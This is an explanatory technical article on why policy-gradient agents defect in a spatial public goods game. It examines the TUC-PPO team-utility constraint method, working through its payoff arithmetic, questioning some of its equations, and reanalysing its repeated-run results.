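# Team utility constraints and cooperation in multi-agent policy-gradient learning

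## Why do agents that learn for themselves end up defecting?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents in a shared environment learn by trial and error to collect more reward. Policy-gradient methods, a common approach, give each agent a probability for every possible action and gradually shift those probabilities towards the actions that earned more reward. In social dilemmas, where each agent gains by leaving others to provide a common good, a population of such learners usually ends with nobody contributing. One remedy is to add to each agent's learning objective a term or constraint that measures how well its group does. *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a public goods game on a lattice. Simple arithmetic mostly explains why the learners fail without this addition, and the lattice game is simple enough to show all of it.

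### Dilemmas and dominant strategies

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic definition of a social dilemma in *Social dilemmas* (1980). Each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it scores higher than any alternative no matter what the other players choose. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma that Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) use as an illustration in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, two cooperators lose 1 point each and two defectors lose 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting is therefore dominant, because it is one point better against a cooperator (0 instead of −1) and against a defector (−2 instead of −3). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of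 strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) notes that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the players meet once, though repeated play can change this.

### The spatial public goods game

A public goods game extends the dilemma from a pair to a group. In the spatial version, the agents sit on a square lattice whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours. An agent and its neighbours form a group of five, and the agent also belongs to the four groups centred on its neighbours, which makes five overlapping groups. Each round, an agent either cooperates by putting one unit into the pot of every group it belongs to, or defects by putting nothing into any of them. Each pot is then multiplied by the enhancement factor r and shared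 equally among the group's five members, whether or not they contributed. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) studied this form of the game in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, and Yang and colleagues used it on a lattice of 200 by 200 agents.

In a group with N cooperators, the payoffs are:

- for a cooperator, rN/5 − 1;
- for a defector, rN/5.

An agent's reward for the round is the sum over its five groups.

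Suppose r = 3.5 and the other members of an agent's five groups contribute 10 of the 20 units they could. If the agent defects, it gets a fifth of the enlarged pots, or 3.5 × 10 / 5 = 7. If it cooperates, it adds 5 units to the pots and gets 3.5 × 15 / 5 = 10.5, which leaves 5.5 after subtracting its contribution. The agent therefore does better by 1.5 if it defects. But each agent gets 5 × (3.5 − 1) = 12.5 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects.

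The 10 units drop out of the comparison. By cooperating, an agent pays 5 units and gets back a fifth of 5r, which is r. Its cooperation margin, meaning the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting with the others' actions held fixed, is therefore

r − 5

for an agent that counts only its own payoff. Nothing about the neighbours appears in it. An agent surrounded by cooperators and an agent surrounded by defectors lose the same 1.5 by cooperating at r = 3.5.

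Contributing raises the agents' total payoff whenever r exceeds 1, because the contributor's 5 units grow to 5r, a net gain of 5(r − 1). At r = 3.5, the contributor loses 1.5 and twelve other agents gain 14 in total. The four adjacent agents and the four diagonal ones each share two groups with the contributor and receive 1.4. The four agents two steps away in a straight line each share one group and receive 0.7.

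Between r = 1 and r = 5, both of Dawes's conditions hold, and universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Above 5, contributing is dominant and the dilemma disappears. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that contributing nothing is dominant whenever r is smaller than the group size. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) also puts the boundary between all-defect and all-cooperate at r = 5 for groups of five in an evolutionary model with an infinite, well-mixed population.

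### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes, its state s, into probabilities for its actions a. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act, scores each action, and changes θ so that well-scored actions become more likely. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common, the direction of change is the average, over a batch of experience, of

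∇θ log πθ(a | s) × Â.

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. The second, Â, is the advantage estimate: how much better the action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a second network output, the critic, which predicts the total future reward V(s) from a state. For one step the surprise is

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(state),

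where R is the reward just received and γ discounts the future. The advantage estimate adds up the current and later surprises with shrinking weights. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so their agents weigh later rewards heavily.

Reusing one batch for several updates can throw the policy far off course. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) guards against this by clipping. Let q be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

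min( qÂ, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

in which "clip" holds q inside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage earns no further credit for rising above 0.6 in that update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. Clipping limits how far the policy travels in one update and leaves the initial direction alone: near the old policy, the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order.

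PPO also usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps trying actions that currently look worse. This bonus only weakly counteracts a dominant strategy. If an agent treats each round as a separate decision, with cooperation margin m and entropy coefficient c, its best probability of cooperating is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/c)). With c = 0.01, the value in *TUC-PPO*, and r = 4.9, that probability is about 1 in 22,000.

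### What makes the learners independent

All 40,000 agents on this lattice use the same network. It takes three numbers for each agent (its current action, how many of its four neighbours cooperate, and the cooperation rate of the whole population) and returns that agent's probabilities of cooperating and defecting. The agents are independent in the sense that training scores each agent's action by that agent's own reward, then averages the resulting updates to the shared network. The separation is more obvious in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which gives every agent a private table of action values and its own reward.

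Suppose everyone cooperates with the same probability x. Average payoff is then 5(r − 1)x, which at r = 3.5 rises by 12.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. An algorithm that adjusted the shared network to raise average payoff would increase x. Independent PPO does not compute that slope, because it never pairs one agent's action with another agent's reward. A contributor gives the twelve others a total of 14 units, but PPO credits those units to the others' own actions. It credits the contributor's action only with the effect on the contributor's own payoff, which is −1.5.

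A better critic does not fix this. Altmann and colleagues point out that baselines, entropy bonuses and centralized critics (critics with access to the whole population during training) still leave each agent optimizing its own return. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about critics. In its tests, a version of PPO whose critic had access to the entire lattice still ended in full defection in all 50 runs at every tested r from 3 to 4.9.

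### Why learning follows the sign of the margin

Russell and colleagues derived the link between the margin and the direction of learning for the simplest policy-gradient rule. An agent keeps one score for cooperating and one for defecting, and a softmax function turns the scores into a probability x of cooperating. Each time it cooperates and receives R_C, its score for cooperating rises by (1 − x)R_C, times the learning rate. Each time it defects and receives R_D, that score falls by xR_D. Cooperation happens with probability x and defection with probability 1 − x, so the average change is

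x(1 − x)(R_C − R_D).

The score for defecting moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Translating scores back into probabilities gives

dx/dt = 2k x²(1 − x)² (R_C − R_D),

with k the learning rate. Everything in front of the bracket is positive as long as x lies strictly between 0 and 1. The sign of R_C − R_D therefore decides which way x moves, and the size of the rewards affects only the speed. Subtracting a baseline from both rewards changes nothing, since it cancels in the difference.

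In a single lattice round the bracket is r − 5. If r = 3.5 and a population starts at x = 0.5, the average payoff is 6.25. Both actions earn something, but defecting earns 1.5 more, so every agent shifts towards defection. The pots shrink and payoffs fall towards 0, but the pressure to defect stays as strong because the margin does not depend on what the others do. Full cooperation is also a resting point of the equation, since the factor (1 − x)² is 0 there, but it is unstable. If the agents defect even occasionally, x starts to fall.

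Russell and colleagues proved that a population playing the prisoner's dilemma over several rounds converges to pure defection in the average dynamics, both when pairs always stay together and when they always switch partners. Each agent's policy is a single number x, so agents cannot respond to what a partner did. If policies can respond, cooperating now may bring cooperation later, and R_C − R_D has to include the return from that later cooperation.

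Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) worked out such a case in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. Both components of the payoff gradient turn positive once the gap between the partner's two probabilities exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. In a simulated population of 2,500 selfish gradient learners, identical learning rates led to unconditional defection. When the learning rates varied from agent to agent, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible collective payoff, because slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the others to benefit from reciprocating too. Selfish gradient learners therefore do not always defect, because they follow the sign of the margin, and in some repeated games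 the other agents' responses make it positive.

In the lattice game, the network's input includes the number of cooperating neighbours, so in principle the network could represent a policy of cooperating when the neighbours do. Experiments are needed to show whether plain PPO finds such a policy.

### Plain PPO on the lattice

As the baseline for *TUC-PPO*, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary PPO 50 times at each setting of r between 1 and 6, for 1,000 iterations per run. Cooperation vanished below r = 5, apart from a trace left by exploration, while every run above 5 ended in full cooperation. At r = 4.9, an agent loses only 0.1 per round by cooperating, so even a slight return from neighbours who answer cooperation with cooperation would have made it worthwhile. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate was still 0.00 to 0.00. At r = 3.3, starting from a lattice with defectors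 in the upper half and cooperators in the lower, defection was complete within 100 iterations.

At exactly r = 5 the margin is zero, so the average update has no direction and chance decides the outcome. The interval for the mean cooperation rate ran from 0.38 to 0.66. Yang and colleagues report that individual runs finished at either 0% or 100%, and the interval matches a split of 26 cooperative runs and 24 defecting ones. The *MAPPO-LCR* experiments included another 50 runs of the PPO baseline per setting and produced the same threshold, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.50 at r = 5. That interval is too narrow for an even split between 0% and 100%, so some of those runs must have ended in between.

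One finding seems to contradict the threshold. With the lattice-wide critic, Yang and colleagues saw cooperation below r = 5 once the entropy coefficient rose above 0.01, and higher coefficients produced it at still lower r. They compare the entropy bonus to mutation and suggest that it helps the population escape from defection. But the cooperation may simply come from the randomness that the bonus rewards. According to the formula for the bonus, a coefficient of 0.5, the largest they tried, gives 12% cooperation at r = 4 from randomness alone. At r = 6 it gives 88%, although full cooperation would give the highest payoff. This is consistent with their finding that a large bonus also held back cooperation above r = 5. The exact percentages depend on how an implementation scales its rewards, but a policy that earns a bonus for being random will cooperate some of the time whether or not cooperation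 raises its payoff.

### Q-learning and imitation

Two older learning rules serve as comparisons in these papers, and neither shows PPO's clean switch at r = 5.

Q-learning stores a value Q for each action in each state, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from it. After each round the agent moves the value of the action it took part of the way towards R + γ max Q′, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then picks the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random choices. The Fermi rule involves no estimate of this kind. An agent compares its payoff with a neighbour's and copies the neighbour's action with probability

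1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K]),

where K sets the amount of noise. When K is small, agents nearly always copy a neighbour who did better and almost never one who did worse.

The cooperation rates below come from the *TUC-PPO* and *MAPPO-LCR* experiments.

| Learning rule | r = 3.3 | r = 4.4 | r = 5 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0% | 0% | mixed results | 100% |
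| Q-learning | under 40% | a little under half | 55% | under 60% even at r = 6 |
| Fermi imitation | 0% | about 76% | partial | 100% from r = 5.1 |

The Fermi rule sustains cooperators from about r = 3.7, well inside the range where defection is dominant, because it compares two agents in different places, whereas the cooperation margin compares two actions of one agent. At r = 3.5, on a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, a cooperator earns 7.6 and the defector facing it earns 4.9, because the cooperator has other cooperators behind it. Imitation therefore favours cooperation here, even though the same cooperator would earn 9.1 by defecting. But borders do not stay straight. A lone defector inside a block of cooperators earns 14, against 11.1 for each cooperator next to it, so imitation spreads defection. These opposing tendencies leave a range of r in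 which both types survive. A population with no cooperators can never leave defection under this rule, because there is no cooperator to imitate.

Q-learning produces its mixture of cooperation and defection for a different reason. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, tracked the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting for a typical agent with mostly defecting neighbours. The difference stayed near zero, usually negative but occasionally positive, so the agent kept switching. They argue that defecting brings a higher immediate reward but tends to return the neighbourhood to the state in which everyone defects and nobody earns anything. An agent that gives weight to future reward learns a low value for that state and sometimes cooperates to avoid it. The cooperators were scattered over the lattice and did not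 form the clusters that imitation produces. In their version of the game, an agent's reward came only from the group centred on itself, and cooperation appeared from r ≈ 3.29, compared with 4.59 for their Fermi baseline.

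## How is team utility built into the learning objective?

Plain PPO drives the lattice population to defection below r = 5 because it scores each action only by the payoff of the agent that took it. A designer can add team utility to the objective by mixing it into each agent's reward, by requiring average team utility to reach a threshold, or by computing one update for the individual and another for the team and then combining them. TUC-PPO mixes team utility into the reward and also sets a threshold.

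### Mixing, thresholds and combined gradients

Reward mixing builds team utility into the reward itself. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among its co-players. In a group of seven, keeping one seventh means that every agent learns from the group's average reward, so whatever raises the total also raises each agent's score. In *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games for multi-agent learning, PPO agents train on individual rewards, on one common reward, or on blends of the two at ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also describes a social term that, instead of averaging rewards, penalizes an agent both for falling behind the others and for getting ahead of them.

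Team performance can be built into the objective as a requirement to reach a threshold. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives the general form, which is to maximize a primary reward while keeping a second reward, the constraint reward, at or above a set amount per step. The standard method is to train the agent on the primary reward plus η times the constraint reward, where η is the multiplier. In the paper's example, one action is worth 10 on the primary reward and −5 on the constraint reward, and another is worth 9 and −1. At η = 0 the agent picks the first action. At η = 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so it picks the second. The algorithm raises η while the requirement is unmet and lowers it when the constraint reward exceeds the required amount, so the right value of η doesn't have to be known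 in advance.

Their agents share a common goal, but the technique also works for selfish ones. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent tries to maximize its own reward minus the multiplier times the cost of violating a shared constraint.

Combining gradients changes the policy update but leaves the individual and team rewards unchanged. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) uses two PPO gradients, one for an agent's own return and one for the average return of all agents. If the gradients agree, the method adds them with fixed weights, which for a basic policy gradient is equivalent to mixing the rewards. If they conflict, the method follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. An earlier method,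 in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the combined gradient to pull learning towards stable optima of the collective objective.

### What TUC-PPO counts as team utility

TUC-PPO grew out of an earlier method by an overlapping group. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PPO-ACT*, trained PPO agents on the same lattice game, first at a high enhancement factor and then at a low one. An agent's reward was its own total payoff. TUC-PPO drops the two-stage schedule and changes the reward. It keeps the payoff from all five groups as the individual reward and adds a team utility, which is

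- for a cooperator, (r/5)(n + 1) − 1;
- for a defector, 0.

The cooperator's formula is the agent's own payoff from only the group centred on itself, where the agent and n neighbours contribute. At r = 3.5, this payoff is −0.3 with no cooperating neighbours, 1.1 with two and 2.5 with four.

A defector in the same position earns rn/5 from that group, or 1.4 with two cooperating neighbours, but its team utility leaves this payoff out. This omission favours cooperation, because if team utility included the 1.4, the defector would still be 0.3 ahead of the cooperator's 1.1 and defecting would remain dominant.

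TUC-PPO's team utility is, in effect, a private bonus for cooperating that grows with the number of cooperating neighbours, with a small penalty for cooperating alone. It does not measure total welfare. Willis and colleagues measure collective success by the sum of all agents' rewards, and Kim and Sycara by the average. On the lattice at r = 3.5, one agent's decision to cooperate raises the sum of rewards by 12.5, whatever its neighbours do. Team utility gives a lone cooperator −0.3 for the same decision, and it never includes what the other twelve agents gain. A defector with four cooperating neighbours scores 0, although its group of five has earned 10 units after costs.

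### The mixed reward and its weight

Each agent learns from the mixed reward

R = (1 − w) × individual reward + w × team utility,

where w is the team weight. Suppose again that r = 3.5 and that the other members of an agent's five groups contribute 10 units. Two of the agent's four neighbours are among the contributors, so n = 2. With w = 0.5, the rewards are:

| Action | Individual reward | Team utility | Mixed reward |
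|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Defect | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

The agent still does better by defecting, but the difference has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.2. Unlike the plain payoff comparison, the mixed reward depends on n, because cooperating adds more to team utility when more neighbours cooperate.

The weight is not fixed. Yang and colleagues compute it from the rewards collected so far:

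w = σ( accumulated team utility / accumulated individual reward ),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In their description of the neural network, σ stands for the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU has no upper limit, so it cannot guarantee the range from 0 to 1 that they state for w. In the weight formula σ must therefore be a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The choice has practical consequences. In a population where everyone has always cooperated, accumulated team utility is one fifth of accumulated individual reward. A sigmoid turns this ratio into a weight of 0.55, and a ReLU would leave it at 0.2.

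If the sums run over the whole population, the weight w in the sigmoid version barely changes. At r = 3.5, each cooperator adds 12.5 to the population's individual rewards and between −0.3 and 2.5 to its team utility. The ratio therefore stays between −0.024 and 0.2, and w stays between 0.49 and 0.55, however the cooperators are arranged. The weight on the team is slightly higher when the team is doing well, so cooperation gets slightly less support as defection spreads. In the example above, the maximum w of 0.55 would reduce the advantage of defecting from 0.2 to 0.07.

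Yang and colleagues also index w by agent, and these separate weights could be unstable. For example, at r = 3.5, two neighbouring cooperators surrounded by defectors each have an individual reward of −0.1 and a team utility of 0.4 after one round, so the ratio is −4 and the weight is 0.02. At r = 3.6, the individual reward is 0.04 and the team utility is 0.44, so the ratio jumps to 11 and the weight to almost 1. Summing over many rounds would smooth out some of this variation, but the ratio stays unstable for any agent whose payoffs sum to nearly zero.

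### The threshold and the multiplier

In addition to using the mixed reward, TUC-PPO requires average team utility to reach τ = 0.5. This average therefore enters the objective twice, through w and through the constraint.

Yang and colleagues justify the value 0.5 by analogy with two-player games, but the analogy does not fit the lattice. They describe 0.5 as corresponding to at least half the neighbours cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and as the Nash equilibrium payoff of a two-player game. On the lattice at r = 3.5, a cooperator with half its neighbours cooperating has a team utility of 1.1, and everyone gets 0 at the single-round equilibrium, where all players defect. If cooperators are scattered at random, average team utility reaches 0.5 when about 48% of the population cooperates. The requirement is achievable at this r because full cooperation gives 2.5, but below r = 1.5 even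 full cooperation falls short.

The penalty depends on the shortfall

d = max(0, τ − average team utility),

which is 0 whenever the population meets the threshold. Yang and colleagues define the penalty as P = ηd and update the multiplier after each batch by

η ← η + ζP,

with a step size ζ of 0.01. They call this dual gradient ascent, the usual name for the price adjustment described earlier, but the textbook rule is η ← max(0, η + ζ(τ − average team utility)). Because P already contains η, their rule amounts to multiplying η by 1 + ζd.

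Because of this difference, a multiplier that starts at 0 stays at 0, and Yang and colleagues give no starting value. A positive multiplier can grow but never shrink, even after the population has far exceeded the threshold. Under universal defection the shortfall is 0.5, so η grows by 0.5% per iteration. It doubles in about 139 iterations and is nearly 150 times its starting value after 1,000. The textbook rule would add 0.005 per iteration, or 5 over 1,000 iterations. The extra η may be an error in the printed equations that is not in the code.

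The full loss, which training minimizes, is

L = L_clip + 0.5 L_value − 0.01 L_entropy + ηP.

L_clip is PPO's clipped objective with its sign reversed, because PPO maximizes that objective and TUC-PPO minimizes a loss. L_value is the critic's average squared prediction error, and L_entropy supplies the entropy bonus. Apart from the signs, these three terms match Schulman and colleagues' combined objective for PPO. The mixed reward enters the loss through the advantage estimates in L_clip and the returns that the critic learns to predict in L_value.

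The last term is new. It multiplies by η a second time, so the penalty in the loss, as printed, is η²d. The standard method, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe it, adds the multiplier term to the reward, where it changes the score of each action. TUC-PPO instead adds a separate number to the loss. This number is computed from team utility that the agents have already received, so it is unclear whether the penalty can affect the policy at all.

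### The network and one training iteration

The shared network takes three inputs for each agent (its own last action, n and the population's cooperation rate g) and passes them through two layers of 64 units with ReLU activations. One output branch then gives the action probabilities, and another gives the critic's prediction. The network has 4,611 trainable parameters.

In any round, g is the same for everyone, so agents differ only in their last action and in n. With two actions and five values of n, the policy in that round consists of ten probabilities of cooperating. Agents with the same last action and the same n cooperate with equal probability, wherever they are on the lattice.

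One training iteration runs as follows:

1. The network computes action probabilities for every agent, and each agent draws its action at random from its own probabilities.
2. The game pays out. The algorithm calculates each agent's individual reward and team utility and mixes them using w.
3. The algorithm averages team utility over the whole experience buffer, which stores the data collected since the last update, and computes the penalty.
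4. It computes the advantage estimates from the mixed rewards and the critic's predictions. Each further step into the future counts 0.94 times as much as the one before.
5. It updates the multiplier η.
6. It assembles the full loss and adjusts the network by gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001.
7. It empties the buffer, and the next iteration begins.

The published procedure for TUC-PPO shows one network update per iteration. Yang and colleagues' otherwise similar procedure in *MAPPO-LCR* includes an inner loop of several updates on the same data. If TUC-PPO makes only one update, clipping never takes effect, because the new and old policies are still identical when the algorithm computes the gradient. The algorithm would then be applying an ordinary policy gradient to the mixed reward.

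### Which parts are decentralized?

Yang and colleagues describe the agents in TUC-PPO as decentralized, and they mostly are when they act. No controller chooses a joint action for the lattice, and the agents exchange no messages. Each agent draws its action from its own probabilities, independently of the others' draws in that round. The team utility is also unusually easy to compute locally, since it needs only r, n and the agent's own action. By contrast, the established social preference terms reviewed in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, such as the penalty for falling behind or getting ahead, require the rewards of every other agent.

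The cooperation rate g is the only input that an agent cannot obtain locally. An agent can count its four neighbours, but something else must work out what fraction of the 40,000 agents cooperated and send out that figure.

Training is much more centralized. Because the agents share a network, each agent's experience changes the behaviour of all the others, and no agent can develop its own policy. Willis and colleagues gave each of their PPO agents a separate network so that they could learn different policies. *SocialJax* compares both arrangements and finds that sharing a network makes training faster, while separate networks keep the agents from all converging on the same conventions.

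Yang and colleagues' equations also pool the constraint, using one average over the whole batch and one multiplier for all agents, although they describe it as requiring each agent to maintain minimum contributions to its local groups. At r = 3.5, a solid block of cooperators covering a little over a fifth of the lattice would satisfy the constraint even if every other agent defected.

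## What did the experiments with the team utility constraint find?

TUC-PPO lowered the value of r at which the lattice population starts to cooperate from 5 to about 3.4. In 50 runs at each value of r, Yang and colleagues found full cooperation in every run from r = 3.7 upwards and in no run at r = 3.1 or below. Between these values, runs with the same settings sometimes ended with everyone cooperating and sometimes with everyone defecting. An agent that cooperates at r = 3.4 gives up 1.6 units of its own payoff each round.

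### One run at r = 3.3

The main demonstration is a single run at r = 3.3 on the 200 by 200 lattice of agents, which started with defectors in the upper half and cooperators in the lower half. TUC-PPO reached full cooperation within 20 iterations, and plain PPO reached full defection within 100. Q-learning took nearly 300 iterations to settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and under Fermi imitation the last cooperators disappeared before iteration 300. Yang and colleagues trained the two PPO methods for 1,000 iterations and ran Q-learning and Fermi imitation for 10,000.

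They then compared the four methods across a range of r values from the same starting layout. They report that with TUC-PPO, all agents cooperate by the end of training whenever r is at least 3.3.

The published TUC-PPO procedure updates the network only once per iteration, but the speed of the run at r = 3.3 makes it doubtful that the code does this. Yang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which moves each network parameter by roughly the learning rate, here 0.0001, per update. Twenty updates would therefore move each parameter by about 0.002. In a network of this size with ordinary starting weights, a change that small could not raise the probability of cooperating from one half to nearly 1. The code probably makes many updates per iteration or uses a higher learning rate than stated.

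### Fifty runs at each setting

The results for r = 3.3 look different in the repeated runs. Yang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the mean cooperation rate and note that each run ended at either 0% or 100%. The midpoint of each interval is the mean, which here equals the share of runs that ended in cooperation, so the number of cooperative runs can be calculated from the intervals.

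| r | 95% interval for the mean cooperation rate | Runs ending in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | none, all runs identical | 0 of 50 |
| 3.2 | 0.00–0.16 | 4 of 50 |
| 3.3 | 0.03–0.21 | 6 of 50 |
| 3.4 | 0.44–0.72 | 29 of 50 |
| 3.5 | 0.76–0.96 | 43 of 50 |
| 3.6 | 0.94–1.02 | 49 of 50 |
| 3.7 | none, all runs identical | 50 of 50 |

These counts also reproduce the width of each interval to two decimal places, so they are almost certainly right.

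At r = 3.3, TUC-PPO reached full cooperation in about one run in eight. The typical result at that setting was full defection, as with plain PPO, so the demonstration run was an exception. The comparison across values of r also seems unrepresentative. If each point came from one fresh run, the chance of full cooperation at all four of r = 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 would be about 6%. Yang and colleagues may have reused a random seed that favoured cooperation, or picked runs that went well. They do not state which layout the 50 runs started from, so a difference in layout could also have contributed. Their conclusion puts stable cooperation at r > 3.6, which fits the repeated runs much better than a threshold of 3.3.

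A later study by an overlapping group, *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. Its agents trained on the same lattice with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each sampled action against others sampled at the same time, and cooperators received a bonus that depended on the population's cooperation rate. At r = 3.6, the demonstration run settled at about 85% cooperation, but the interval from 50 runs was 5% to 22%.

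### What the average means

At r = 3.4, all 40,000 agents cooperated in 29 of the 50 TUC-PPO runs, each earning 12 units per round. In the other 21 runs, they all defected and earned nothing. The mean cooperation rate is therefore 58%, although no population ended near that level. The average payoff across runs is about 7, the same as in a population where a steady 58% cooperated, but agents in any single run earn either 12 or 0. Q-learning's 55% at r = 5 instead reflects cooperators and defectors coexisting in one population.

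The standard deviation is also misleading here. At r = 3.4 it is about 0.5, nearly the largest possible for values between 0 and 1, although each individual run ended in a completely uniform state. The interval at r = 3.6 extends to a cooperation rate of 102% because the usual formula places equal margins on both sides of the mean. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives roughly 90% to 100% for 49 successes in 50. At r = 3.7 the runs do not vary, so the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

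The same pattern occurs elsewhere in machine learning. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the accuracies fell into a high cluster and a low one. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, partly because a larger share of runs succeeded, while the results for a single seed could jump suddenly from one size to the next. On the lattice, the mean also rises gradually from r = 3.2 to r = 3.6 because more runs succeed. Someone who made only one run at each r would see a jump from 0% to 100% somewhere in that range, and could see it at a different r if they repeated the runs.

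A count of cooperative runs is a more informative summary of the TUC-PPO results than the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) rejects the mean and standard deviation in favor of the interquartile mean for a reinforcement-learning experiment in which about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. For TUC-PPO, the interquartile mean would be 0 at r = 3.3 and 1 at r = 3.5, which would hide the six successes in the first case and the seven failures in the second.

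### Three starting layouts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors matters. They used the half-and-half layout, a random layout in which each agent starts as a cooperator with probability 0.5, and a layout of defectors only. For each layout, they show a run at r = 3.0 and another at r = 3.5.

| Starting layout | r = 3.0 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
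| Half-and-half | full defection within 100 iterations | full cooperation before iteration 40 |
| Random | full defection within 80 iterations | full cooperation before iteration 40 |
| All defectors | cooperation rises to about 50%, then falls to zero | full cooperation within 40 iterations |

The outcome depended on r but not on the layout. The captions describe the random and all-defector starts as harder for cooperation than the half-and-half start, but the reported times do not show this.

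In the all-defector start, TUC-PPO agents keep their assigned actions only until the first step, when each agent draws a new action from the probabilities that the shared network gives it. The network is still untrained, and its random weights produce similar scores for both actions, so each agent cooperates about half the time. This explains the early rise to 50% cooperation at r = 3.0. The all-defector start is therefore a less severe test for TUC-PPO than for Fermi imitation, which can never leave universal defection.

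In the all-defector layout, every agent gives the network the same inputs: its last action was to defect, none of its neighbours cooperates, and the population's cooperation rate is 0. All 40,000 agents therefore cooperate with the same probability. If that probability is one half, the all-defector layout becomes the random layout after one step.

The half-and-half layout broke up almost as fast. In the *GRPO-GCC* experiments, cooperators and defectors were mixed across the lattice from the first iteration. In a *MAPPO-LCR* run at r = 4.1, the half that had started as defectors had more cooperators than the other half after the first step. Such a reversal is possible because an untrained network can respond to its inputs in either direction.

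The three layouts are therefore nearly the same experiment, run with the same kind of untrained network. Plain PPO would leave the all-defector grid just as quickly, since its network also starts random. Team utility makes a difference only once training begins to favour one action over the other.

Yang and colleagues could have run a more demanding test by training the population with plain PPO at r = 3.5 until cooperation vanished and then switching to TUC-PPO. Any cooperators would then be rare and usually alone. Both parts of the mixed reward favour defecting for a lone cooperator, so the population might never recover.

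The layout runs also could not have detected a modest effect of layout. At r = 3.5, 86% of the repeated runs succeeded, so three successes in a row would occur about 64% of the time even if layout made no difference. At r = 3.0, no runs succeeded. An effect would be easiest to detect at r = 3.4, where runs split almost evenly between success and failure, but even with 50 runs per layout, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be detectable.

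If the layout matters so little, something else must determine which runs succeed at r = 3.4. The starting weights of the shared network are a more likely cause than the individual random draws, because a slight lean towards cooperation in those weights affects every agent at once. With 40,000 agents cooperating at a probability of one half, the draws change the cooperation rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

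Yang and colleagues' results do not support their other conclusion, that cooperators under TUC-PPO form stable clusters that limit their contact with defectors. When a run ends at 100% or 0% cooperation, only one type of player is left, so there are no clusters separating cooperators from defectors. The only clusters they describe in their results appeared in the all-defector run at r = 3.0, and defectors soon replaced them.

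### The effect of the entropy bonus

Yang and colleagues found that only the entropy coefficient made a clear difference among the settings they examined. When they raised it above 0.1, all agents cooperated only at a higher r. They attribute this to noisier policy updates and less reliable value estimates.

A simpler explanation, which also applies to plain PPO, is that a larger entropy bonus rewards agents for staying random. According to the formula for the bonus, an agent's probability of defecting is below 1 in 40,000 only when the cooperation margin exceeds 10.6 times the entropy coefficient. The required margin is therefore about 0.11 at the default coefficient of 0.01 and 1.06 at a coefficient of 0.1, and a larger margin requires a higher r. These figures are approximate, but the direction agrees with the experiment.

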